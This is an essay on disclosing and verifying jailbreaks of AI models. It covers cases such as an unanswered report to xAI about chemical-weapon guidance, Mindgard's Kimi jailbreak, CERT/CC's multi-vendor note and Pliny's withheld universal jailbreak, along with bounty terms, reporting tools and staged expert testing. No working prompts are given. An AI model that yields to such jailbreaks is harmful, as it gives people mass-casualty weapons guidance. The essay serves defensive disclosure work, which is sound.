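In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak of its model, using the address that the company's bounty programme gives for problems with model behaviour. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply.

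xAI may have read the email and acted on it without telling him. If so, its later model doesn't show much sign of it, since chemistry was the cheapest subject in which FAR.AI could jailbreak Grok 4.5 in 2026. That test used other techniques, so it cannot show whether Barton-Cooper's still worked. Without a reply, he had no way to know whether to keep waiting, send more evidence or try someone else.

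Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain this kind of silence. In 2024, legal scholars warned that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, as evidence that companies care about liability. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 and later retreated from that position, while Anthropic opposed it from the start.

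This is a possible motive, but no evidence links it to xAI's silence in particular, and an understaffed inbox is at least as likely an explanation. Ignoring a report is also a poor way to avoid a record, because the finder keeps a copy of the email. A plaintiff's lawyer might use that copy to show that a company received a clear warning about chemical weapons and sent back an automated message.

A Chinese developer, Moonshot, was also slow to respond. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, says that in July 2026 it found a way past the safeguards of two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that once the jailbreak worked, the models would discuss any subject and even volunteer advice on other harmful ones. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of the BBC's report,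 gives the sequence of events:

- On 27 July, Mindgard emailed Moonshot about the problem.
- About a week later, it wrote again.
- On 12 September, 47 days after the first email, it published a blog post.
- Later in September, the BBC asked Moonshot for comment. Mindgard says that Moonshot got in touch only after this.

Moonshot told the BBC that it values outside contributions and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. It also emailed Mindgard to ask for more information, and said that its model had generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. That result is reassuring only if the tests included strong jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

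Mindgard's claims also warrant some caution, because the company sells security testing and benefits from the publicity, and it did not show that Kimi's answers would work in practice. Garraghan defended publishing by saying that Mindgard had told Moonshot first and was withholding the essential details of the method.

Forty-seven days is shorter than the usual software embargo of a few months, but an embargo is an agreement, and Moonshot had not replied. Once a company has ignored two messages, waiting longer protects its users only if it is quietly working on a fix. Publishing without the method was a reasonable compromise. It put pressure on Moonshot and gave attackers little to copy, although they did learn that the two models had a weakness worth looking for.

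In both cases the finder had written to the developer privately. Moonshot answered journalists after leaving two emails unanswered, which is discouraging for anyone who finds a jailbreak and has no press contacts.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

A developer monitoring the use of its model cannot easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker, because both send harmful requests and rephrase them after a refusal. The researcher may lose an account, and the company could also accuse them of breaking its terms of use. Joining a bounty reduces the risk because it comes with permission. Anthropic can identify participants because it has them register with an email address linked to their HackerOne account and limits them to authorised testing on the copy of the model that it provides.

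People who aren't part of a bug bounty programme have to rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against them. Anthropic makes this promise in both its 2025 disclosure policy and its 2026 bug bounty policy, and it covers anyone who makes a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy's rules. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a report within three business days.

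It is doubtful whether these promises cover jailbreaks. The 2025 policy applies to technical flaws in Anthropic's websites and systems and excludes red teaming of the models. The 2026 policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic invites people in both policies to email it about jailbreaks, so suing someone who did so would be strange and would look terrible. But the invitation does not make it clear that the safe harbour applies.

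The protection has gaps even for researchers it covers. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. It promises not to sue, but it does not promise to keep the researcher's account open, and for someone who tests models for a living, losing access may be more likely than a lawsuit. The researcher also cannot make payment a condition of reporting. Offering to explain a jailbreak in return for $10,000 would forfeit the protection, even if the price was fair.

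Some of the rules make sense for software but fit jailbreaks badly. Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists. With a broken login page, one successful login is usually enough. But to prove that a jailbreak is universal, a researcher has to collect harmful answers to many different questions. A cautious researcher who stops after two or three may be told that the finding is narrow. A rule written for jailbreaks could specify how many answers a finder may collect and what to do with them afterwards.

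The disclosure terms are more favourable to researchers. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish, will never try to stop them reporting similar flaws to other companies, and wants each affected organisation to get a separate report. But it asks them to wait for its written confirmation before publishing, and it sets no deadline for giving it. If Anthropic were slow, a finder who wanted to keep the safe harbour might have to wait indefinitely.

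Legal threats can also backfire on the company that makes them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn companies against overreaching with threats or breaking promises to people acting in good faith, and give the example of an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities. A finder who expects a legal threat in response to a private report may prefer to post anonymously.

### Payment and the private market

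OpenAI pays more for exceptional software flaws than for jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional critical flaw can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and bonuses account for the rest of the $172,000. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, which is less than the $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak. The two offers differ more in scope than in reward, because OpenAI pays for many kinds of software flaw but its standing offer for jailbreaks covers only biology.

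Finders can also earn money legitimately through contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. A contest is less useful to someone who already has a jailbreak than to someone who enjoys looking for them, unless it covers the model the jailbreak works on and the kind of harm it enables.

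0DIN, which keeps the jailbreak catalogue mentioned earlier, sells access to reports that it hasn't made public. Its *Public Disclosures* counts 92 public entries and 767 hidden ones, so about 89% are hidden. 0DIN advertises "hundreds of days of early access" to the hidden reports and says developers use the same reports to patch their systems.

This is very different from selling a jailbreak to criminals, because the developers get the information too. The customers may also have a good use for it. For example, a bank that runs a chatbot on a commercial model could test whether a technique works on its product and add its own filter without waiting for the developer.

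But early access also lets more people learn the technique before the public does, and any of them could leak or misuse it. A delay of hundreds of days is much longer than a typical software embargo, and 0DIN has a commercial reason to keep it long, because a report loses its value to customers once everyone can read it for free. The counts do not show how many of the 767 hidden techniques still work. If developers have blocked most of them, the delay mainly deprives researchers of useful data. Otherwise, the safety of the arrangement depends on how carefully 0DIN chooses its customers.

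## How does one report reach every affected developer?

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several developers' models usually has to tell each developer separately. Any developer the finder leaves out stays exposed, and the others each have to fix their own model, keep the jailbreak secret and agree on a shared publication date.

### Why several companies are harder than one

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may not know which companies to tell. If her technique works on the four chatbots she has accounts with, testing a fifth means opening another account, probably rewriting her prompts, and breaking another company's usage policy. Developers also want more than a model's name. Longpre and colleagues point out that Claude comes in several versions and modes and runs inside other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. The makers of those products may have their own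 filters to update.

Companies also fix things at different speeds. Suppose company A blocks the technique in 5 days, company B in 21 and company C in 60. If A announces its fix at once, even if only to credit the finder, attackers learn what to try on the others, and B's users are exposed for 16 days and C's for 55. Waiting for C avoids this but lets the slowest company set the announcement date.

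A longer list of recipients also makes a leak more likely. If ten people at one company know the technique, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With ten people at each of eight companies, it is about 33%.

An embargo can only give time to those who can still act, mainly companies that run models on their own servers, including those that host open-weight models for others. Researchers cannot delay publication until every downloaded copy of an open-weight model is fixed.

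The software industry handles this by coordinating disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a programme that aims to have the agency, the affected companies and the finder disclose at the same time, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

### Two jailbreaks and eight AI services

The coordinator CERT/CC has tried this approach on jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) covers one jailbreak reported by David Kuzsmar and another by Jacob Liddle. Both led a model away from its rules through ordinary conversation, with almost the same wording on each service. Kuzsmar's jailbreak affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's affected all of these except Meta AI.

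CERT/CC published its note on 25 April 2025. The companies had received very different amounts of warning:

| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Statement in the published note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (maker of Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
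| Microsoft (maker of Copilot) | Not listed | – | – |

CERT/CC does not explain why X was notified a month after most of the other companies. It names Copilot as an affected service but does not list Microsoft among the companies, so a reader cannot tell whether or when Microsoft received a warning.

Jailbreaks fit awkwardly into a system built for software, as DeepSeek's reply shows. The company called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its architecture, and said it would keep improving the model's protection. CERT/CC's table marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, although the main text lists DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek probably meant that the jailbreak didn't count as a vulnerability, rather than that it didn't work.

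CERT/CC says that various companies provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it published only DeepSeek's statement. Others may have replied privately. Customers still could not learn from the note which services had changed or whether anyone had tested the changes.

CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own but said the number of affected systems made an attack more likely. Its published note credits both finders and describes the general idea behind each jailbreak without giving prompts to copy.

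In this case, CERT/CC contacted seven companies on behalf of two people, which gives some support to using a coordinator. But its note is weak evidence that the companies acted, and a finder would have had to retest each service to know whether the flaw was gone.

### One form for every developer

Kuzsmar and Liddle knew where to report their findings, but Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers do not know where to report theirs. They also found that these researchers know even less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts do.

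The team compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, coordinators and incident databases. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a US non-profit, had 53. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already gone public or was about to, which can determine how urgently a company needs to act. Eight of the systems had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations, but the team found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

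Their answer is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool whose code anyone can inspect and adapt. It accepts every kind of AI flaw, a principle that Longpre and colleagues carry over from their earlier paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). A report goes through these stages:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the last answer is yes, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities instead, because even keeping the evidence may be illegal.
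2. The finder identifies the affected systems and describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, though the form can show up to 30.
3. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. A finder who prefers to handle everything alone can download it and stop there.
4. Otherwise, the finder chooses recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. The tool suggests recipients based on the models named in the report, then sends it to them.

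FLARE-AI can also convert a report into CERT/CC's format, and it is designed to send reports of flaws that affect many systems to CERT/CC's process for cases involving several companies.

This would save the researcher with four vulnerable chatbots a lot of typing, but it would not tell her about the fifth, because the suggested recipients depend on the models she names. Researchers who discussed the form with the team were unsure whether they should select every affected model or whether the form should let them indicate how widespread a flaw was. A coordinator could help more than a form by testing the technique on models the finder had not tried.

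In the summer of 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found, and noticed confusing terms and questions that needed an "unknown" option. These sessions improved the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

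Developers also have to be willing to read a standard report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established policy. Jailbreaks were among the problems companies most often ruled out of scope. FLARE-AI can deliver a jailbreak report to such a company in seconds, but the company can still ignore it.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

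Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party that does more than deliver reports. Their proposed clearinghouse would have four functions:

1. It would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are and setting limits on what they may reveal.
2. It would grade each jailbreak on one scale, which all the leading developers would help to write. Outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were really dangerous.
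3. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, with a limited embargo. It would also help developers share fixes, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
4. After the embargo, it would help finders publish under their own names and pay them from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

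CERT/CC already does much of the third job. The shared training data would be a useful addition, because if company A has already produced variations on a jailbreak, as in Peng and colleagues' method, companies B and C could train their classifiers on those variations instead of producing their own.

Independent grading has been tried less often. Longpre and colleagues describe one example from the hacker conference DEF CON 32, where participants submitted reports of AI flaws and an independent panel settled disputes. A clearinghouse would need such a panel all year, with experts who could judge reports on anything from malware to nerve agents.

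Identity checks might keep out some of the people a clearinghouse most needs, because many jailbreakers use pseudonyms. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows anonymous reports through VINCE, a platform hosted by Carnegie Mellon, though CISA warns that anonymity limits how much a finder can take part in discussions of a case. A clearinghouse could reasonably accept anonymous reports but require identification from anyone who wants payment or access to another person's technique.

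### What the developers already share

The largest US developers have a private arrangement for exchanging jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are piloting it.

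The agreement covers flaws in leading models (such as jailbreaks), threats to those models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing its own models. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, since regulators may be suspicious when rivals exchange confidential information.

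The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have used the agreement to share collections of jailbreaks and that the information has helped them improve their models' safety. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had said that the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The update answers part of that criticism, but it doesn't give the number of jailbreaks shared or indicate how quickly companies warn one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

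Five of the eight companies whose services appear in CERT/CC's note belong to the Forum, but DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X do not. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies, which might eventually include some of these three.

An outside finder also cannot rely on the agreement to spread a report, because it allows members to share jailbreaks but does not require them to. If the researcher with four vulnerable chatbots tells only OpenAI, she cannot assume that Anthropic and Google will hear about it.

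### The US government's clearinghouse

The US government has set up an AI clearinghouse, but it is for software vulnerabilities, and the order that created it does not mention jailbreaks. President Trump issued that order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help distribute patches.

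The programme, Gold Eagle, began in July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it uses AI models to find flaws in ordinary software. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, helped build the part that receives reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the system removes duplicates and opens a case in VINCE for each remaining report that meets the usual requirements.

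Someone who used a jailbroken model to find a security hole in a web browser could therefore report the hole through Gold Eagle. The jailbreak would be better reported through VINCE, since CERT/CC has handled jailbreaks before. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, stresses that Gold Eagle adds to existing disclosure programmes rather than replacing them.

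Even for software, experts consider the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, but they think the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

Gold Eagle's legal basis was also uncertain. The programme relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits and competition claims when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and a senior official told The Record that the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Even if renewed, the law might not help much with jailbreaks. A technique that makes a chatbot explain how to make a nerve agent poses little threat to a computer network, so a company that shared it could not safely assume that the law applied.

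### Is there a duty to report?

Laws on incident reporting may not cover a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. If a regulator counted only events that had caused harm, a confidential report of a working jailbreak would not qualify, even if the jailbreak gave access to dangerous information. The jailbreak could become part of a reportable incident once a criminal used it.

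The Frontier Model Forum thinks companies should mostly report near misses through voluntary channels. It argues that companies will share less if sharing a finding triggers a legal duty, and that very broad duties would overwhelm regulators with minor reports. These concerns are reasonable, though stricter rules would also burden the Forum's members. A narrow duty could avoid most of these problems. For example, a law could require a developer to notify a coordinator within a few days of confirming a universal jailbreak that gives real help with mass-casualty weapons. Few reports would meet that test, and rival companies would no longer depend on the first recipient choosing to share what it learned.

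### Leaks, governments and missing companies

A collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. But every recipient still gets a copy, so the tool replaces one large target with several smaller ones. A clearinghouse that hosted jailbreak data for training classifiers would be a much more attractive target.

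This risk is a reason to store less, but not a strong reason to abandon coordination. Jailbreak collections already exist at the companies that receive reports, among the Forum's members, and at 0DIN. A coordinator could send the full prompts directly to affected developers and keep only a general description, the test results and the dates. Those records would be enough to manage an embargo and publish statistics, but not to retest a fix later.

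Governments might want to use a jailbreak themselves. The executive order has the Treasury consult the National Security Agency (NSA) in forming the clearinghouse, and the NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting US systems. An intelligence agency could benefit if a flaw in a foreign company's model went unfixed. It has less need to jailbreak American models, because the order also sets up a voluntary way for their developers to give the government early access. A foreign developer such as DeepSeek or Mistral AI might therefore have more reason than OpenAI to distrust a coordinator with US government funding, such as CERT/CC, whose vulnerability notes CISA sponsors.

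Officials could also overreact, as Anthropic argued they did with Claude Fable 5. If a jailbreak worked on several companies' models, the government might restrict whichever company the report named first and leave equally vulnerable competitors alone. Telling officials about all the affected models at once would make that mistake less likely, but it could lead to a wider shutdown.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan to tell governments and developers at the same time would be safer if the first notice to governments left out the method. Officials need to know early how dangerous the flaw is, which models it affects and when fixes are due. They need the prompts only if they are going to test the safeguards themselves.

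Companies that refuse to take part are a harder problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to engage, and no coordinator can make an unwilling company change its model. But a coordinator can warn a company and publish without its permission. CERT/CC named all the affected services in April 2025, even though most of the companies had given it nothing to publish. This might be harder for a clearinghouse that relied on developers for its bounty fund, because a company that disliked the publicity could stop paying.

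## How does a withheld technique get tested by outside experts?

On 24 July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, who is known for publishing jailbreaks, announced one that he was withholding. He said it worked on all models and in every category he had tried, and that it might be impossible to patch fully. He invited experts in red teaming, security, safety and policy to contact him.

Pliny said he held back partly because he feared "more model bans." He didn't say which bans he meant, but he probably had in mind the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too. A jailbreaker could reasonably fear that publishing a strong technique would cause everyone to lose access to another model.

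Pliny also said that publication would not make the world more dangerous. This is consistent with withholding the technique, because his stated worry was how governments would react. Outside experts could test his claim, because it is about uplift.

The announcement drew both praise and scorn. By December 2026, there was no public sign that any expert had examined the technique, any developer had fixed it, or Pliny had released it. Some experts may have seen it privately and kept quiet, but the claim remains unverified.

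### Is the claim plausible?

Part of Pliny's claim is easy to believe, because AISI has found jailbreaks in every system it tested, as Davies says. But AISI's experts could develop a new technique for each system, while Pliny makes the much stronger claim that a single technique works on all of them.

Five days after Pliny's announcement, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that is a useful baseline (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). If Pliny's technique works on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it succeeds where all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations of mostly public methods failed. FAR.AI's results don't rule this out, since the team presumably did not have his technique.

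Pliny's record justifies testing the claim, but not accepting it without a test. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast episode from December 2025, credits him with jailbreaking every leading model. Six months later, Anthropic disputed his claim about Fable 5, as SecurityWeek reported.

Wider testing can also narrow a claim about all models. When Barton-Cooper first tried his own jailbreak in September 2025, it worked on three of four leading models. He later ran it on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 harmful requests. It succeeded at least 84% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models, but never on the three most recent Claude models he tried. None of the 23 came from OpenAI, so even this larger test could not have supported a claim about every model.

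### What testers have to establish

Different tests need different people, and most of those people do not need to see the technique.

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Does the technique work for someone else? | A red-teamer who did not help to find it | The full technique and the developer's permission |
| How many models does it work on? | Red-teamers with access to several companies' models | The full technique and each company's permission |
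| Which kinds of harm does it unlock? | Specialists in each subject | The answers, and permission to handle them |
| Does it provide uplift? | Specialists working with red-teamers | The answers, and the results of the same tasks on freely available tools |
| Does a fix survive variations? | A red-teamer who understands how the technique works | The full technique, the date of the fix and permission to keep testing |

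The person who finds a jailbreak can't give others permission to test it on a company's model. An expert who accepts Pliny's invitation and sends harmful requests to Claude breaks Anthropic's usage policy, just as Pliny would. Permission from Anthropic would not cover another company's model, such as GPT-5.6. Testers can run open-weight models on their own machines without an account, subject to the licence and the law, but these models are so easy to jailbreak that success on them proves little.

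To reproduce a result, testers need the exact model version, the date and the settings, including whether the model reasons before it answers. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak succeeded on 99% of requests to Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off but only 24% with it on. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, turning reasoning on raised the rate from 92% to 99%. Two honest testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same technique. Developers can also change a classifier at any time, so the finder and the tester should run the technique on the same day. Otherwise, it might fail for the tester only because the company had fixed something in between.

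Specialists then have to read the answers, because a confident and detailed answer can still be wrong. A biologist at the testing organisation SecureBio reviewed some of the biological answers Barton-Cooper had obtained from Gemini and Grok. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, but the models still gave extensive, usable detail on subjects with a high risk of misuse. A red-teamer without training in biology could easily have missed the flaws or failed to recognise that the detail was usable.

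The uplift test compares what a person can do with the jailbroken model to what they can do without it. Suppose that specialists choose 20 tasks, and a person using search engines and freely available models can complete 11 of them. With the jailbroken model, the person completes the same 11 and two more. The success rate with the technique is 13 of 20, or 65%, but the technique has added only two tasks. Pliny's view that publication would do little harm looks reasonable if those two are trivial, but not if one of them is a missing step in making a nerve agent. The specialists therefore have to judge how much the extra answers matter as well as count them.

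To test a fix, red-teamers should write their variations before the developer releases it and keep them secret until afterwards. A developer that saw them in advance could train its classifier on them. If the fix then blocks the original prompt but only 30 of 50 variations, the classifier has mostly learned to recognise one example.

No test can fully confirm that a technique is impossible to patch. Testers can show that it survived particular fixes, and each failed fix makes the claim more credible, but developers have to know the technique before they can try to block it. The most alarming part of Pliny's claim is that his technique can't be patched, and that part will be the hardest to check as long as he withholds the technique from developers.

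### Proving something without handing over the technique

A finder who wants to prove a claim without revealing the technique can start with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code.

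Suppose the technique is a text *m*. The finder chooses a long random string *r*, combines the two, and publishes the code

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is the hash method. Later, the finder reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives *c*. The random string prevents people from guessing likely texts and comparing their codes with the published one. To cheat by substituting a different text, the finder would need two inputs with the same code, and finding such a pair by brute force would take roughly 2^128 attempts.

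A published hash proves that the text describing a technique existed by the date the hash appeared. This can settle a dispute about who found the technique first, and it lets testers confirm that they all received the same version. It does not prove that the technique works, since nobody can tell from a hash what the text contains. A finder could also publish hashes of 50 untested ideas and later reveal only the one that succeeded.

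A live demonstration can show that a technique works. The experts should choose the goals, because a finder who chooses them can leave out those on which the technique fails. The experts should also control the connection to the model, because watching someone else's screen would not settle which model wrote the answers. The argument over Pliny's Fable 5 screenshots was partly about that question.

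The finder should not be able to rewrite the prompt for each goal, since that would demonstrate the finder's skill rather than a universal technique. One solution is for a neutral operator to run a small program. The finder loads the technique into the program, which checks the text against the published hash. The experts supply their goals, and the program inserts each one and returns only the model's answers. The experts then know, without reading the technique, that the text the finder committed to earlier produced those answers.

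The number of goals tested also matters. If the technique succeeds on all 20 goals drawn at random from a long list, the experts can be 95% confident that it works on at least 86% of the list. With five successes out of five, that figure falls to 55%.

Such a demonstration can expose the technique if the model runs on a company's servers, because the company receives the whole prompt. Depending on what records the company keeps, its staff may be able to find the technique later. A finder who wants to keep a technique from OpenAI therefore cannot safely demonstrate it on GPT-5.6.

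The experts also won't learn why the technique works, which they would need to know to judge a fix or predict which other models are vulnerable. Even the person who found it may not know. Barton-Cooper removed the six components of his jailbreak one at a time to see which mattered, an experiment that requires the full text. Without one of them, the jailbreak almost completely failed against several models. Removing another, which he had expected to matter, made no difference.

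Institutions sometimes rely on their reputation instead of outside testing. When the GAO got attack plans from four chatbots, it withheld the prompts and labelled the platforms A to D. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the report never identifies which company's model produced which plan. People can believe the jailbreaks worked because of the GAO's standing, but customers can't use the result to choose a safer chatbot, and other researchers can't check it against a particular model. Someone who reports a jailbreak under a pseudonym can't expect the same trust and would have to provide more evidence.

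### A staged release, step by step

Outside experts have no standard procedure for testing a withheld jailbreak. A workable one could borrow from coordinated disclosure and give each group only what it needs.

1. Record the claim. The finder writes down the technique, the models and settings, and the results so far, including failures. The finder then publishes a hash of this document.
2. Tell the developers. Every developer whose model is known to be vulnerable receives the full technique on the same day, either from the finder or through a coordinator. Each also receives a few redacted answers and a proposed end date for the embargo.
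3. Appoint lead testers. Two or three red-teamers receive the full technique and try to reproduce it. The finder should not choose all of them.
4. Bring in specialists. Experts in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity receive the answers in their own field and compare them with what is freely available. They do not receive the technique.
5. Brief officials and policy experts. They receive a summary of which models are vulnerable, how serious the harm could be and when the developers expect to have fixes.
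6. Retest. Once a developer says it has a fix, the lead testers try the original technique and their secret variations.
7. Publish the verdict. The testers say what they confirmed and what they could not, even if the technique failed.

If the technique looks dangerous, the finder should tell developers without waiting for outside testing. Reproducing a jailbreak on several models could take weeks, and developers can start on a classifier in the meantime. If the finder is unsure whether the result is real, having one trusted tester check it first could spare several companies a false alarm, but the check should take only days.

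The testers' agreement should cover where they may run the technique, what they may store and whom they may tell. It should also include the exceptions that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want in developers' NDAs, so that a tester can warn governments and any other company whose model is vulnerable. The finder should not be able to veto the testers' verdict.

The testers also need to agree on what counts as success before they begin. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for a public rubric that a biosecurity or cybersecurity expert could apply, and mention BioTIER as an existing standard that could inform one. Testers could use the same rubric for a withheld technique. If they set the pass mark after seeing the results, the finder and the developers would each have reason to argue for the mark that suited them.

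One person should keep a log of who received which version and when. The agreement also needs an end date, after which testers delete their copies of the technique but keep their results. How much the finder should publish at that point is a separate decision.

Barton-Cooper has used a simpler version of this approach for his own jailbreak. He gave the full prompt to the affected developers he could reach and published test results and a general description. AI safety institutes and affected developers can apply for a fuller account by giving their name, organisation and intended use. Some developers have fixed the problem, while others have released new models that are still vulnerable.

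### How likely is a leak?

Suppose that 20 people receive the full technique and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Most people would accept a 1% risk of losing control of a dangerous technique through one careful expert, but the 18% risk from sharing it with 20 such experts is much harder to defend. If only five of them receive the full technique and the other 15 see answers or summaries, the risk falls to about 5%.

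The length of the test affects the risk of a leak as much as the number of testers does. If each tester has a 1% chance of leaking the technique each month, rather than over the whole test, a group of 20 has about a 70% chance of leaking it within six months. A group of five that finishes in two months has about a 10% chance.

| People with the full technique | One month | Two months | Six months |
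|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 70% |

The 1% figure is invented, and real risks are not independent. If all 20 testers keep the technique in one shared folder, a single stolen password exposes it. If they are close colleagues, each may talk too freely, assuming the others already know. The calculation is most useful for comparing plans, since nobody can measure the true risk for a particular group.

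The log could help trace a leak if each tester received a slightly different version of the prompt. This might discourage carelessness, but a deliberate leaker could reword the prompt first. Small changes to a jailbreak can also affect how well it works, so the finder would have to check each version and publish its hash.

Keeping the technique completely secret also carries risk, because somebody else may find it. Barton-Cooper and Pliny separately developed jailbreaks based on a similar idea, within months of each other. If there is a 20% chance that an attacker will discover a technique within six months, a 10% chance of a leak may be worth accepting to get the vulnerability fixed within two. But if the experts only confirm the finder's claim and no developer learns anything, sharing the technique with them adds the risk of a leak without reducing the risk of rediscovery.

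### The comparison with GPT-2

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In February it announced the model but released only a small version, citing concerns about misuse such as mass-produced fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it gave some outside research groups early access so they could study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

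OpenAI had much more control over its release than a jailbreaker does. It owned the model, so it could offer a smaller, less capable and presumably less dangerous version, and watch what people did with each version before releasing the next. A jailbreak may fit in a single message, and there is no obvious way to release a weaker version of it.

OpenAI was also deciding about its own product, whereas a jailbreaker's technique puts other companies' products and their users at risk. OpenAI could postpone the next stage if something went wrong, but once a tester has leaked Pliny's technique, he can neither hold it back nor fix the models himself.

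But OpenAI did not have complete control either. In August 2019, two recent graduates published a replication of the full model, about three months before OpenAI released the original. A staged release can delay access only until someone else produces the same thing, and this is probably a greater problem for a prompt than for a model that takes expensive computers to train.

### Who chooses the testers?

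An open invitation lets the finder pick sympathetic testers. Pliny leads BT6, which Latent Space describes as a collective of 28 hackers devoted to "radical transparency" and open-source AI security. Its members probably have the skills to reproduce a difficult jailbreak, but a favourable verdict from his own group would convince few people who already doubted him. Nothing suggests that Pliny planned to rely on them.

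During the trouble over Fable 5, Anthropic showed the White House's report on the jailbreak to the bug bounty expert Katie Moussouris. According to an account quoted on Willison's weblog, Anthropic was not paying her. She said the report described IT experts asking Fable 5 to help find and patch bugs. Her expertise makes her opinion valuable, but the company with the most to gain from a mild verdict had chosen her. The technique might also unlock more than the report contained, which she could not learn from reading the report alone.

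A mixed panel would be more convincing. The finder could name one lead tester, the affected developers another, and a body such as AISI a third. All three should disclose any work they have done for the developers or with the finder. If they disagree, they can publish separate conclusions. This takes longer than asking the finder's friends, but only three people need the full technique.

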